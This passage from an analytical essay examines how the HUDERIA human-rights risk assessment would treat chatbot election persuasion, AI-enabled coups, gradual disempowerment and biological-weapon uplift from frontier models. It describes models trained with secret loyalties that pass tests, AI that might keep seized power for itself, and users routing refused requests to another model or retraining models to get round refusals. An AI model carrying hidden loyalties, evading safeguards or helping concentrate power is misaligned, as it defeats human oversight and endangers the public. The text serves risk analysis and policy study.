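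Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions about 41% more than a static 200-word text did. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Combining the most effective techniques moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

Model size and the use of personal information about participants mattered less than many people had feared. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Giving people a lot of information worked best, but models that did so also made more false claims. With the right training, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. This makes an assessor's job harder, because the developer of the original model may never learn that someone has retrained it.

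*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, studied real elections. It randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who favoured the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 points towards Trump |
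| Canada, federal, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The movement towards Harris was roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier US presidential campaigns. The chatbots mostly used facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks. Some of these claims were false, and in all three countries the models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

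*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 participants. Chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. The main obstacle was exposure, because a campaign can buy space on television but cannot easily get millions of undecided voters to talk to its chatbot. The estimated cost per voter persuaded was $48 to $74 for chatbots, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but traditional methods were much easier to expand.

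That obstacle is smaller for the company that runs a popular chatbot, since people already bring their questions to the chatbot. The experiments show what could happen if the company, a government or a hacker secretly instructed it to support a candidate, or if it had a consistent political slant that nobody had noticed. They do not show that it changes votes in ordinary use, because it normally has no such instruction.

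It is also debatable whether persuasion is a harm at all. Democracy depends on people changing their minds, and a voter who learns something true from a chatbot has arguably benefited. Area 16 refers to manipulation and deception but does not explain how to distinguish them from legitimate argument. False claims and hidden instructions are fairly easy to classify, but an accurate chatbot that tends to mention one party's successes first is much harder, and a team assessing its own product would be tempted to call that behavior helpful.

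### A small shift and a narrow margin

Simple arithmetic shows how a minor effect on individuals could change an election. Suppose that some voters use a chatbot, that it favours one of two candidates and that nothing else offsets its influence. Each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by two:

change in margin = 2 × number of users × net share of users who switch

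The table applies this to two real elections and shows the net share of the chatbot's users who would have had to switch to erase the margin. It does not imply that a chatbot affected either result.

| Contest | Margin | If 5% of voters used the chatbot | If 25% did | If 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania 2024, second place against third | 2,740 of 9.2 million votes | 0.30% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
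| Poland 2025, presidential run-off | 369,591 of 20.8 million votes | 17.7% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

In Romania, if a quarter of voters had used the chatbot, the result would have changed if about 0.06% of those users had switched their votes. The Polish run-off was also close by ordinary standards, but 3.5% of users would have had to switch to overturn it, which seems unlikely without a deliberate and very effective effort.

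The percentages in this table can't be compared directly with the points in the experiments, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale will usually vote as before. A rough conversion requires further assumptions. If 40% of the 3.9-point shift in the US experiment lasts until election day, and each remaining point leads 0.1% of users to switch, then about 0.16% of users would switch. Among 2.3 million Romanian users, a quarter of those who voted, this would mean about 3,600 switches and a change of about 7,200 votes in the margin.

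The assumption about switching is a guess, and the experiment used a chatbot that was trying to persuade people who had agreed to talk to it. An unintentional slant would presumably have a smaller effect, but an effect 60% smaller than this estimate would still have been enough to change who came second in Romania. A team therefore cannot safely dismiss the hazard just because its product moves each person only slightly.

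HUDERIA can account for this result. The scale of the harm to each user is close to zero, but its scope may be millions of people, and an election determines who governs for years. An assessor could rate the impact as severe under the calibration rule, but might reasonably give priority to something else under the rule for human rights, where the impact would count as a minor effect on many people.

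### Several chatbots at once

Voters use products from several companies, and HUDERIA's questions on scope allow for this. An assessor considers whether a system has cumulative effects on present and future affected persons beyond the impact already identified. The assessor also considers "big picture" questions about whether the system might contribute to wider harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law when it operates in coordination, or merely "in tandem", with other systems that serve similar purposes.

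These are probably the best questions in HUDERIA for finding systemic hazards. Suppose an election has a margin of 50,000 votes, and three chatbots each have two million different users. If each chatbot led a net 0.5% of its users to switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, it would change the margin by 20,000 votes. Each developer could correctly conclude that its own product could not have decided the election alone, but together the three would change the margin by 60,000 and reverse the result.

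If one of the chatbots favoured the other candidate, the combined change would be only 20,000 and the result would stand. A developer therefore needs to know which way its competitors' products lean as well as how many people use them. Guessing that they lean the same way because companies train their models on similar material is not a good basis for an assessment.

A developer could test competitors' public chatbots, but it cannot find out much of what it needs to know. Other businesses build products on its model and add their own instructions. People who download an open model can retrain it without telling anyone. Nobody can observe how users vote, and a company that tried to find out would create a serious privacy problem. The influence of chatbots is also hard to separate from that of television, social media and friends.

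Smuha called this the problem of many hands and found it at three levels: the components of a system, the people within an organisation, and the network of organisations that use similar systems. At the third level, there may be no single cause. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), identified a similar gap in EU law. EU rules for safe AI concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals, but some societal risks build up through repeated exposure to lawful AI systems.

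Environmental law suggests a possible solution. A factory can measure its own emissions, but a public body has to measure the air across a city. Smuha proposed that an agency monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency collects independent information about the environment. She admitted that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but thought it could be broken down into more concrete elements.

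Some of the necessary measurements already exist for elections. A developer could repeat the *Science* experiment with its own chatbot, without telling it to persuade anyone, and report whether users' opinions moved and in which direction. An electoral authority could then combine the results from all the major companies with survey data on how many voters use each product. HUDERIA gives a developer a reason to run this experiment, but it does not require the developer to share the result, and it does not assign anyone to combine the results.

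## AI used to seize or concentrate power

Romania could repeat its election because officials, judges and the security services still accepted that voters should decide who governed. Someone who used AI to take over a state might not need their agreement. HUDERIA's headings for democracy and the rule of law look better suited to this hazard than to any other large-scale one, since they cover the institutions that would obstruct a takeover. Two papers from 2025 describe how people could lose control of their governments, either because a small group deliberately seizes power or through a gradual process that nobody plans.

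### A coup that needs few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and that all of them can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, its members got into the building and voted the decree down within hours, partly because many soldiers were reluctant to stop them.

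Davidson and colleagues argued that AI more capable than people could remove this check in three ways.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. This might happen one department at a time, and each step might have a good justification, such as lower costs or faster decisions. Once AI systems made up enough of the army and the administration, the leader could ignore an election result or a court ruling, because few people would be left who could prevent it by refusing to cooperate.

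The leaders of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally in tests but served them at critical moments. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, until systems that shared it were running in the army or the government. The plotters would not have to control every military unit, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

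A few people could also have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. If AI took over AI research, the leading project might quickly pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders, or officials who supervised it, could then use vast numbers of copies of its AI for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, building up their power until they were able to seize control.

To prevent people from using AI to seize power, Davidson and colleagues wanted developers to prohibit their models from helping with coups, let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also wanted governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

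### How plausible is the coup scenario?

The scenario requires AI that can do most of what soldiers, officials and strategists do, and robots may take longer to reach that point than software. Armies are cautious buyers and would test such systems before relying on them. But testers mostly look for faults, and anyone who built a secret loyalty into a system would intend it to pass their tests. A government that feared a foreign rival might also cut the testing short.

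Someone who plots to seize power using AI in place of human supporters has nobody left to check that the AI is obeying. If the AI has other goals, it may keep the power for itself. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but the deterrent weakens as developers get better at making AI do what they want. Everyone else would lose self-government whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control.

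Competition is probably the best reason to doubt the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe. If several companies and governments have AI of similar quality, defenders can use theirs to expose a plot or resist it. Davidson and colleagues largely agreed, which is why they recommended sharing access. Their scenario is most convincing if one project gains a long lead. But a head of state who automates the army does not need such a lead, because that person already commands it.

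### How citizens could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that does not depend on anyone plotting to seize power. It argues that societies serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures also depend on human work and thought, so they have to meet people's needs to some extent. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

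In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, much of the money now spent on wages would go elsewhere. Companies that kept humans in charge would fall behind faster competitors, so managers might hand decisions over to AI even if they had misgivings.

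Kulveit and colleagues expected something similar to happen to states, which depend on their citizens in three main ways:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. One that lived mainly on taxes from AI would have less reason. The authors compared it with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and tend to depend less on their citizens.
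- **Security.** Soldiers and police officers come from the population. They can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automation would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance might enable a state to stop protests before they grew.
- **Law.** People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion when they do. If AI did much of this work, the law could become so complex that citizens could not follow it without AI's help.

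Life might well improve at first, with less crime and petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to recommend and draft laws. Kulveit and colleagues called this *relative disempowerment*, because people would have less influence even if they were richer. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to obtain necessities. The researchers thought this could plausibly end in human extinction.

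### Would people let it happen?

Even if people notice the problem, they may struggle to use one institution to correct another. Parliament could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues argued that this would make citizens depend on the state just when the state depended less on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that limited AI on its own might also fall behind others that did not.

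Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, found the scenario too deterministic because it describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Its feedback loops all make the danger worse. Jedlička pointed out that people's reactions to a technology depend on what they believe about it, and that those reactions can change its course. Strikes, bans or new political movements could interrupt or reverse the trend.

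This is a fair criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* as a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* did state that intervention is still possible, and it suggested several measures, but it said little about who would fight for them. The criticism is less reassuring about the hazard itself. Jedlička expected that AI could provoke major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, and a government facing unrest would have a motive to automate its police. Resistance is also most likely to succeed early, while the state still needs the people resisting.

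### Where HUDERIA would record the danger

Both scenarios fall under HUDERIA's area 17, the rule of law, which covers the separation of powers, judicial independence and oversight of the executive. The Council of Europe's list of sectors also has an entry for political institutions, which covers the supremacy of the constitution, the courts' role in balancing powers and "delegation of the legislative function". This entry would apply to a ministry that wanted to use AI to draft its laws, and it suggests considering both democracy and the rule of law.

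The list would give companies and armies less help. None of its sixteen entries for private services includes the rule of law among the relevant areas, not even the entry for security and public safety, although the entry for the police does. The list has no entry for the military, so a team assessing an autonomous weapon would have to identify the relevant areas without it.

The severity of an AI-enabled coup would be easy to judge, because a permanent end to free elections would affect everyone in the country, and the calibration rule for democracy gives weight to widespread and lasting effects. Probability is harder to judge, because HUDERIA generally bases it on the kind, quantity and quality of information indicating that a risk is likely to materialise. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so there is little of this information, and a team could take the lack of evidence as a sign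 that the danger is remote and stop at triage. HUDERIA also allows qualitative judgement, so a more careful team could work out the steps a coup would require and check how many its system makes easier.

The table shows which questions in the COBRA Resources would be most useful for the three routes to a coup.

| Route | Most relevant questions | What they do not cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Flaws in the human system that AI replaces; disruption during the change; high levels of automation | The loss of people who could refuse an unlawful order |
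| A developer builds in a secret loyalty | Motives and opportunities for malicious actors to corrupt the system | Whether the developer's own leaders might be those actors |
| A few people have exclusive access | The system's reach once fully deployed; use for new purposes | Who can use the system before its release, and whether anyone else has one as good |

The first row shows a problem with HUDERIA's questions about human control, which treat it mainly as a safeguard. They ask whether operators have enough training to intervene and whether people can override the system. This makes sense for a model that wrongly accuses parents of fraud. But an army of robots that carries out every order from the president is dangerous because it is under human control. An assessor would have to find out who controls the system, whether that person could use it against a court or parliament, and who could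 refuse.

### When the assessor stands to gain

In a coup, the officials or developers who carry out a HUDERIA assessment could be the people seizing power. A president's office could assess the president's own security system. A company director who had a model built with a secret loyalty could approve the report declaring it safe. Most of the team might know nothing about the plan, and their honest answers would make the report more convincing.

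HUDERIA addresses the assessors' own power in one part, the positionality reflection, where team members consider how far their background and institution are "sources of power and advantage". This could help a well-meaning official notice how much authority a new system would give the ministry, but it would not stop someone who wanted that authority.

Consultation could help more, but HUDERIA's emphasis on vulnerable people suits other harms better. To assess the risk of a coup, a team would also need to consult people with considerable power, such as judges, opposition leaders and senior officers, because the plotters would have to overcome or bypass them. HUDERIA permits this because its stakeholder analysis covers anyone who may affect the system or be affected by it. But consultation is optional, and a plotter would have good reason to skip it.

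Secrecy makes matters worse. A government preparing to stay in power illegally would probably describe its new systems as essential to national security, and could then cite the treaty's national security exclusion as a reason not to assess them. Without knowing what the systems did, outsiders could hardly check whether the government was still respecting democratic institutions. Although an honest defence ministry could use HUDERIA anyway, a dishonest one would not, and the public and perhaps even parliament would be unable to tell which kind they had.

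The obvious remedy would be an independent assessor with access to the model, its training data and records of who used it. HUDERIA comes close to recommending one. List B warns that a system's safety may suffer without transparent processes, including peer review and independent expert evaluation. But it gives the expert no right to enter the premises or publish their findings.

### When there is no single system to assess

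Self-assessment could miss the gradual scenario even though no plotter is concealing anything, because every assessment under HUDERIA begins with a particular system and its purpose. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the combined effect of thousands of systems, most of which would be useful. Kulveit and colleagues stressed that the drift could occur even if each AI system followed its instructions. Testing the systems one by one might therefore find nothing wrong.

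*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies routes to disaster, makes the same point. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many AI systems, with no single agent whose action leads to one defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen "downstream", by managing how society takes up AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Developers can do little of this by changing their models.

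An assessor who judges each use of AI separately could miss the combined effect. Suppose a government has 200 offices of equal size and replaces their staff with AI, one office at a time. The assessor could truthfully report each time that the change affected 0.5% of the original civil service, even for the last office, after which no official would be left who could refuse an order.

HUDERIA's zero questions could encourage this way of thinking, because they draw attention to the "marginal risk" of introducing AI into an existing setting. For one office, that risk is close to zero and the savings are real. The question about systems that operate "in tandem" would instead prompt the team to consider the other 199 offices. But a team that noticed the trend would still have to explain why its own project should stop when it contributed so little to it. Stopping might also achieve nothing if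 a rival agency, company or country went ahead anyway.

A periodic review would help only if the team compared the present with the situation before the first office changed. If the team compared it only with the situation at the previous review, the loss would look small every time.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed ways to measure the overall decline in people's influence. For the economy, they suggested tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, as well as the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For politics, they suggested measuring the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic procedures still influence outcomes. A statistics office could start measuring some of these now, but others, such as the influence of democratic procedures, would be very difficult to measure. Kulveit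 and colleagues also called for further research on the tipping points beyond which people's influence would be seriously compromised. An assessor could therefore use the measurements to show that influence was declining, but not to determine how much decline was too much.

### How one developer's safety policy compares

Developers of frontier models have written their own safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which it describes as including existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It links certain levels of AI capability to precautions, some of which are the company's own plans and others recommendations for the whole industry.

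One Anthropic threshold directly relevant to coups covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples, but for now evaluates only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. This scenario is close to the third route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which one project pulls ahead of all others.

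At that point, the policy recommends that a developer show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not get significant help from AI in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require internal rules and monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The developer should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into its models, which would cover at least some secret loyalties. These recommendations address the possibility that the assessor is a source of the danger much more directly than anything in HUDERIA does.

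But these are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. Under that constitution, the models must also refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This rule could stop an executive from simply asking a model for help, but an executive who could retrain the model might get around it.

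Anthropic has had difficulty protecting against insiders before. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of one of its security standards. Outside review became somewhat stronger in April 2026, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, gained the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers. This is a real check, but the reviewers depend on the evidence the company lets them see.

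Other companies' policies may cover more or less than Anthropic's. A capability threshold can alert a developer to a sudden advantage over rivals, but it is much less useful for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues thought could happen without any single breakthrough. It would also do little about a president who automated the army with ordinary models from several suppliers. HUDERIA has headings for both cases because it starts from the institutions that could be harmed rather than from what a model can do.

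HUDERIA sets no threshold for those headings comparable to Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress. An assessor can write that a system threatens the separation of powers, but HUDERIA offers no way to tell whether the threat has grown since the last review. One workable measure would be the number of people whose cooperation someone would need to use the system against a court, a parliament or an election. The assessor could estimate this number for both the new system and the whole institution, before the first system was introduced and again at every review. The count would not reveal a secret loyalty, and a dishonest assessor could falsify it. But if it fell from several thousand to three, an honest team would have a strong reason to object without estimating the probability of a coup.

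## A small chance of mass death: a frontier model that could help make a biological weapon

A deliberate epidemic, unlike even an automated coup, does not require control over a state's institutions, and a few people with the right skills might be able to start one. Those skills are rare, and most people who have them do not want to kill anybody. A frontier model that could take the place of a missing expert would weaken this protection. But removing the relevant knowledge from models would make them less useful to scientists, who use much of it to develop vaccines and treatments. Knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses is usually called "dual-use".

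An assessor therefore has to deal with a harm as severe as any, whose probability is probably small and certainly disputed.

### Do models help beginners?

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. Two controlled studies from February 2026 measured it for beginners in biology, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

The uplift was large on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to leading 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert results, though the experts had no AI and only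 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so participants were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The laboratory results were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, without a teacher, participants attempted tasks based on the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

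The AI group did have a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or helped them greatly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that the models' frequent wrong advice explains some of the AI group's failures. Some people had taken the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on practical experience that no chatbot can supply. The paper re-examined one task using the group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing suitable materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both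 suitable materials and a suitable method, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the earlier advice.

The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who started with the wrong materials might have failed anyway. Measuring how much today's models help would take a new trial, but the original result is only weak evidence that they are safe. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warned biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard.

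### What developers and governments have found

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, lists that model as having probably crossed the lower threshold and records that Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

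By June Anthropic was less sure about the higher threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These are a company's conclusions about its own products. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the next version, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for the higher threshold, run more tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

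The British government's findings are also mixed. Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a demanding design task from start to finish.

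There is less evidence about what people do with the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could also support a weapons programme. All of them were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. One reseller built a service that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. In another case, the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models left a researcher with only its weakest models, which limited the help available.

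Tests had clearly shown that Anthropic's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the company wrote that it could no longer say this of its current models.

### Where an assessor could record the hazard

A recent release can serve as a test case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that share one model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations, such as those doing biomedical research, that apply through a verification programme.

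If Anthropic had run this release through HUDERIA, the team would have had to decide during scoping whether "the system" meant Fable with its safeguards or the underlying model. It would have been wise to assess both, since safeguards can fail and a thief might steal the model without them. The team would also have listed the intended purposes, which include programming, finance and science, but not weapons.

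Three questions in the COBRA Resources would have allowed the team to record the hazard anyway:

- **B.4.1** concerns the motives and opportunities that a system offers to people who want to breach, corrupt or misuse it.
- **B.6.7** concerns repurposing, including "dual-use" and "capability escalation". The Council of Europe notes that the potential for it often comes from design decisions such as transferable models and open interfaces.
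- **C.6.1** concerns malfunction, misuse and malicious application, and how these could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The impact itself fits most obviously under area 1, which covers physical and mental integrity and human dignity. The legal provisions listed there include the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, but the description centres on the use of force by law enforcement and the treatment of people in custody. It also mentions that some countries require investigations into how public authorities act when health or life is in danger, and that protection may extend to "various other situations" in which people's physical or mental integrity is at stake. The examples of AI risks are opaque decisions, faulty design, dehumanisation and manipulation. The provisions listed from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights omit Article 2, the right to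 life, presumably by oversight.

Mass death from a biological weapon clearly violates the right to life, so the team could record it under area 1 on a plain reading of the text, but it would have to think of the hazard on its own.

A line-by-line reading of the April 2026 edition found none of the words "catastrophic", "weapon", "general-purpose" or "frontier". Apart from the two terms in B.6.7, the closest matches are "large language models" and "generative AI". B.6.2 gives the first as an example of technology that is hard to explain, and area 14 mentions the second in connection with harm to children. "Lethal force" appears in the entry for the police, and "disasters" appears in the entry for emergency services, which is about managing the aftermath of disasters.

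HUDERIA is meant to apply to any AI technology, so it can cover a hazard without naming it. But it does name many specific harms, including identity theft, wrongly denied benefits and the possible effects of rent arrears chatbots on tenants. The Turing proposal had already used "catastrophic" for its top level of gravity, so the word was available when HUDERIA was written. A user who learns from HUDERIA's examples will learn to look for harms like these rather than for mass death.

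### When "unlikely" ends the assessment

After mapping the impacts, the team reaches triage. Under HUDERIA, the rest of the process may be unnecessary if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely", but further steps "may be justified" if the team has identified "serious potential impacts". A biological attack is both unlikely and serious. HUDERIA does not establish which condition takes priority, and the first has no exception for severe harm. A team that accepted Anthropic's April description of the risk as "very low but not negligible" could therefore have stopped at triage.

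Multiplying probability by deaths shows what it might be setting aside. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

| Event | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with a model's help | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| The same attack, 100 times less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| The same attack, 10,000 times less likely | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 |
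| Likely accident with one victim | 6 in 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

Most people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance unlikely, but here it means 10,000 expected deaths. The team could stop after triage in the first three cases but not in the last, which has the fewest expected deaths.

Nobody can measure the probability of such an attack, so the figure of 10,000 expected deaths is falsely precise. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, there would still be 100 expected deaths. To dismiss the hazard because the estimate is uncertain, the team would need to be confident that the probability was below about one in ten million, and none of the studies comes close to supporting such confidence.

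A better objection is that some risk would exist without the model, and the developer should be responsible only for the risk the model adds. HUDERIA encourages this comparison in its zero questions, which mention marginal risk. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills ten million people would be one in a thousand without the model, and the model multiplies it by 1.4, the central estimate from the laboratory trial. The model would add 4,000 expected deaths. At the upper end of the trial's range it would add about 16,000, and at the lower end it would slightly reduce the expected deaths. The trial measured success at laboratory tasks, not attacks, so these numbers are not forecasts. But a trial can find no significant difference and still leave harm on this scale possible.

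Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. If each developer compares its new model with competitors' current ones, each can report a small increase in risk, even though the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

HUDERIA's advice on combining variables does not resolve the problem. Its suggestion for human rights leaves out grave harm to many people, perhaps because such harm is obviously severe. The difficulty in this case is weighing high severity against low probability, and HUDERIA gives no advice on that.

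### Reversibility for the dead

The definition of reversibility refers to the *degree* of restoration that is possible for affected people. It therefore still applies when people die, and reversibility takes its worst value because they cannot be restored at all.

Reversibility becomes less informative when the harm is death, because one death and ten million deaths are equally irreversible and only scope can distinguish them. This is a reason to consider the variables together, not a fault in the definition.

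A more practical danger is that a team gives an entire epidemic a single rating for reversibility. If an epidemic infected a billion people and killed ten million, 99% of those infected would survive and many would recover completely, so the team might call it largely reversible. It should separately assess the deaths, the illnesses, and the lasting damage to hospitals, schools and public trust. HUDERIA allows this because the team goes through each impact and each affected group in turn.

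### Victims nobody can identify in advance

The developer of a frontier model has no list of the people it might harm, whereas the tax authority in the Dutch benefits affair had a file on every family it might harm. The victims of a biological attack could live in any country and might never have used an AI model. In HUDERIA's terms, the affected group is nearly everyone, so the step of identifying affected people is quick but not very useful.

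HUDERIA's questions about vulnerability would still help a little by leading the team to consider who would suffer most, such as older people, people with weak immune systems and those who live far from a hospital. The answers might affect how governments prepare, but they would barely affect the developer's decision, because a safeguard that prevents the attack protects everyone.

Consultation is harder to adapt. The team cannot ask future victims for their views, and a public survey would reveal little about what a model can do in a laboratory. The team could instead consult virologists, public health officials and biosecurity specialists. HUDERIA suggests that users consider engaging outside experts, although its example is expertise in human rights law. A group of ordinary citizens might also help judge how much risk of mass death to accept in return for faster medical research, since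 virologists should not decide that alone.

The team would also have to consider the attackers, who count as stakeholders because they may affect the system. No team can consult them, and some may not know what they are contributing to. Anthropic noted that thousands of researchers worked in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, and that most of them believed their research was basic or defensive.

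HUDERIA encourages users to publish their findings and their plans for managing impacts. This would have helped parents challenge a decision in the benefits affair, but a detailed account of which dangerous tasks a frontier model does well, and where its safeguards are weak, could help an attacker. A developer could publish its general conclusions and show the details only to a government body or a trusted reviewer, but HUDERIA gives no guidance on how to decide what to withhold from the public.

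### Only prevention is left

The last two options in HUDERIA's mitigation hierarchy, restoring people's situation and compensating them, cannot help people who have died. Governments could treat survivors and support bereaved families, but no company could afford to compensate for millions of deaths. Mitigation therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does beforehand, when it can still change the model, restrict who uses it or decide not to release it.

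HUDERIA's order of preference already supports this. But a team would have to weigh the safeguards' drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the filter was stopping too many harmless ones, while continuing to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Each wrongly blocked request may have delayed legitimate research. The researchers affected are easy to find and likely to complain, while the people the filter protects will never know that it protected them.

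Filters also cannot reliably detect a scientist's intent. In two of the cases Anthropic described, toxin research went ahead largely unhindered because the company had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users.

Iterative review could be more useful than restoration or compensation. HUDERIA recommends that reviews respond to new forms of misuse, and a developer can learn from failed attempts, blocked requests and banned accounts before a disaster. Review would come too late only if the first successful misuse were the catastrophic one, or if copies of the model were already beyond the developer's control.

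### The case for trusting the assessor

A defender of HUDERIA would object to this reading of the triage sentence, which describes a conclusion that a team could reach but doesn't have to. Three of the four variables (scale, scope and reversibility) concern severity, and all three would take extreme values in this case. HUDERIA also explicitly permits thresholds, so a developer could adopt a rule that any impact that could kill more than a thousand people gets a full assessment, however unlikely it seems. A careful assessor could go further and treat irreversible mass harm as enough reason to withhold a model until its safeguards have passed independent tests.

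Developers have made similar decisions without HUDERIA. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections against help with weapons after its models' test results had improved, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. HUDERIA would have allowed this decision, and a team could have justified it by the severity of the harm alone.

This defence is sound as a reading of the text, because HUDERIA permits a rigorous assessment of catastrophic hazards. A team that stopped because a possible mass killing was "unlikely" would be choosing badly among the options the text allows. But the defence depends on the assessor to supply both the rule and the motive to apply it.

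### What an ordinary team would probably do

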